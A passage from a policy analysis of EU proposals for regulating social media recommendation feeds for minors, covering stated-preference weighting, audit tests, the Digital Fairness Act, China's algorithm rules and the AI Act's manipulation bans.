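Platforms would have to apply the design duties to every user unless an age check has shown that the user is over 18. A 40-year-old who refuses the check would get the minors' feed. The rule would remove the advantage of lying about one's age when signing up. If engagement-based feeds earn more, it would also give platforms a reason to press adults for proof of age, and some adults would object to that on privacy grounds.

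The proposal would also stop under-15s from opening their own accounts on most social media, though parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most an hour's use a day.

The authorities that enforce the DSA would enforce these rules too, so the Commission would supervise the largest platforms. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design", and Rijo reports that large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Kids Act draft sets 15 as age for unsupervised social media* that a leaked draft went further and would have barred very large platforms from launching new features until the Commission cleared them or up to 30 days had passed. A platform could wait that long to launch a new product like Instants, but not to release every update of a model that retrains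 every few minutes.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree, and the Commission has been collecting comments (European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). Parliament may want stricter rules. In November 2025 it adopted a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025)). Members had called for a ban on recommending content to minors based on engagement or profiling (European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*).

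### How much weight is "primary"?

While the default setting applies, a minor's own watch time should probably count for nothing. The harder case arises when someone has switched engagement-based recommendations back on, because the feed may then mix both kinds of signal. A simple version of the formula is

score = w × S + (1 − w) × E

where S is how well a video matches the user's stated interests, E is its predicted watch time, and both run from 0 to 1. "Primary weight" would seem to require a w above 0.5. Suppose a girl has chosen football and cooking as her interests, and the platform sets w at 0.8:

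| Video | S | E | Score at w = 0.8 | Score at w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.970 |
| Pasta recipe | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.965 |
| Low-calorie "what I eat in a day" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.943 |

The low-calorie video ranks first at w = 0.8, although stated interests have four times the weight of watch time. All three videos match her interests almost equally well, so watch time determines which ranks first. This will often happen in practice, because earlier stages of the funnel have already discarded most videos that do not match. In this example, the football video ranks first only if w exceeds about 0.89.

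A company could also technically comply while giving stated interests a much smaller weight. If it gave them a weight of 0.2 and each of eight engagement signals a weight of 0.1, stated interests would have the largest single weight but only a fifth of the total. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by having the law compare stated interests with all engagement signals combined. But the weights mean little unless the law also fixes the scale of each signal, because watch time measured in seconds can outweigh any match score between 0 and 1.

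What counts as a stated preference is also unclear. Choosing "football" from a list clearly counts and lingering on a video clearly doesn't, but likes, follows and searches fall somewhere between. If platforms are allowed to treat likes as stated preferences, the rule could give more weight to the signals that would have brought Molly Russell more of the harmful content she had liked.

Surveys raise a similar problem because people answer so few of them. A teenager who watches 400 videos a day and answers one question a week gives an opinion on one video in 2,800. The platform has to predict her other answers, and her watch history is one of the best predictors it has. A model trained to predict whether she would say she wants a video is therefore predicting a stated preference from engagement signals, and a company could describe the model as based on either.

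The default also seems to have the same gap as California's SB 976, because it covers only signals from the minor's own behaviour. A platform could apparently still use how long other cooking fans watched a cooking video to predict how long a girl will watch it.

### Checking the ranking after retraining

A regulator who reads the weights in the code will miss changes that come from retraining. If retraining makes E vary more from video to video, watch time will have more influence even though the weight w has not changed.

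A better check would measure influence directly. The platform could store several thousand anonymised profiles and, after each retraining, rank the same candidate videos for each profile three times: once unchanged, once with different stated interests, and once with a different watch history. These invented results show how many of the top 20 videos might change:

| What the tester replaces | Old model | New model |
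|---|---|---|
| Stated interests | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Watch history | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The old model passes because stated interests affect the ranking more than watch history does, but the new one fails, even with identical weights. Software could run this test overnight, and the regulator could choose the profiles and repeat some of the runs. The test requires access to the platform's systems but, unlike a sock-puppet audit, doesn't require convincing fake accounts.

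The regulator would need a second test to measure how long user feedback affects the feed. The 2025 guidelines recommend that feedback have a "lasting impact", as the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes. In a 2022 study of YouTube with more than 20,000 volunteers, the Mozilla Foundation found that pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a channel prevented 43%. A test over several weeks would show whether platforms have improved on these rates.

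### Does ranking by stated preference help?

The most direct evidence comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they asked 806 Twitter users about posts from their own timelines, some selected by the platform's engagement-based algorithm and others the latest from accounts the users followed. The algorithm showed more posts that were angry and hostile to political opponents than the chronological timeline did. Users slightly preferred the posts it selected overall, but not the political ones.

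The researchers then reordered the posts by whether users had said they wanted to see more like them. The new order contained less anger and hostility. It also tended to favour posts from the user's own political side, so part of the improvement may have come from showing people fewer of their opponents' posts. A stated-preference feed could therefore leave people calmer but less exposed to other views.

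The study supports the direction of Article 10 but provides little evidence of how the article would affect children. The participants were adults who judged a small number of posts at a single point in time. Nobody retrained a model on their answers, so the study cannot show how a feed would develop after months of learning from stated preferences.

The commercial cost may be smaller than platforms fear. Tom Cunningham, Sana Pandey and colleagues (2024) reviewed public evidence with industry experts for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but also that adding other signals, such as survey answers about individual items, can increase retention further. This may not reassure parents worried about screen time, since a feed that teenagers like better may keep them on the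 app longer.

### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

The Commission chose a milder approach for adults. On 11 November 2026 it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. That would partly address the complaint that the DSA mentions the concept only in its recitals.

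Article 17 of the new proposal covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in.

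Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the choice so tiresome that people blame the law. Her fear is reasonable, given how few people used Meta's optional safety tools. She also asks whether a company could use the off switch as a defence when a feature is manipulative enough to be unlawful anyway.

The listed features belong mainly to the interface, so an adult could switch off autoplay and still have a feed that ranks by watch time. Two other provisions may matter more for ranking. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply to a feed that distorts how long people stay, even if they buy nothing. The proposal would also prohibit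 manipulative interfaces in general, but whether ranking is part of an interface is debatable.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, a period that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as short. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to this proposal, too.

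### China's ban on models that induce addiction

China has regulated the aims of recommender systems since 1 March 2022, when its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect. Article 8 requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly, and forbids models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Article 12 encourages companies to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, which is close to what TikTok calls dispersion.

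The authorities have enforced the provisions mainly through registration and campaigns. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China published the first 30 entries in August 2022. The public entries describe each system's purpose and how it works, but give no figures on what users see. In November 2024 the agency and three other government bodies began a campaign against "information cocoons" and addictive recommendations. They told platforms to avoid pushing highly similar content, inspect their own systems by the end of the year and correct any problems.

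Fines under the provisions are tiny for a large platform, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). Chinese platforms have stronger reasons than fines to cooperate, since the same authorities can suspend parts of a service and control much else about the business. A European regulator with narrower powers could not expect the same response to a vague rule.

The ban on inducing addiction also doesn't appear to prohibit optimising for the time users spend. Three years after the ban took effect, Kuaishou still presented longer use of its apps as a success in its OneRec report. Without a definition of addiction or public data on heavily exposed users, outsiders can't tell whether the regular reviews have changed much.

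### Why the AI Act rarely reaches an ordinary feed

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Under Recital 29, the harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator would not need to identify one video that caused it.

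The bans are hard to apply because a system must meet every condition of a ban, a point the Commission stressed in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. If a girl's feed had filled with dieting videos, a regulator relying on the first ban would have to show that the company used a prohibited technique, that this appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, that she then did something she would not otherwise have done, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely.

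She can see every video, so the technique is hardly subliminal. The company would say that ranking by interest is ordinary business, and recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law. The regulator would also need evidence of what she would have done with a different feed, which is hard to get for the same reason that preference shift is hard to measure.

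The second ban is more promising for children, because it applies even without a manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a game that analyses children's behaviour and offers personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. A feed that mixes dull videos with an occasional irresistible one is somewhat similar. But the regulator would still have to prove that the feed exploited the child's age, distorted the child's behaviour and made significant harm reasonably likely. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would be easier to enforce, since the regulator would only have to show that a design is likely to encourage excessive use.

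### Rules on inputs and rules on outcomes

Article 10 mostly regulates inputs, meaning the signals a ranking may use. California's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s is a stricter rule of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, describes it as going further than the DSA. An inspector can check inputs before anyone comes to harm, and rules on inputs stay the same however often the model changes.

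Rules on which inputs a feed may use can also remove useful information. If a girl swipes past every dieting video within a second, a feed that learns from this engagement signal will show her fewer. Under the KIDS Act's default, she would have to find a button to get the same result. Legislators could avoid this by letting platforms use implicit signals to show minors less of something but never more. The more basic objection is that a permitted input can produce the same harm, as when a girl with an eating disorder chooses "weight loss" from the list of topics.

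An outcome rule would target that harm and leave engineers free to choose the method. For example, the law could require that no more than 1% of a platform's minors spend four weeks with sensitive topics making up over 30% of their feeds. Meta's settlement has no target of this kind. The rule would cover harmful stated preferences as well as harmful watch time. But someone would have to classify the videos and justify the thresholds, and a company could hold feeds at 29% or relabel dieting videos as cookery. On a platform with 10 million minors, the rule would also allow 100,000 of them to be heavily exposed.

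Exposure would be a better outcome to regulate than illness, because a platform controls exposure and can measure it within weeks. Rates of depression change slowly and have many causes, so a platform could break a rule on illness because of a recession, or comply by luck.

The two approaches work better together, with the input rule as the default and an exposure limit for the few topics that are dangerous in large amounts. The proposal's duty on repeated encounters could include such a limit, but no number has been reported for it, or for Meta's settlement or Ofcom's code. If Parliament and the Council set a number, regulators could check compliance in the feeds that platforms already log.
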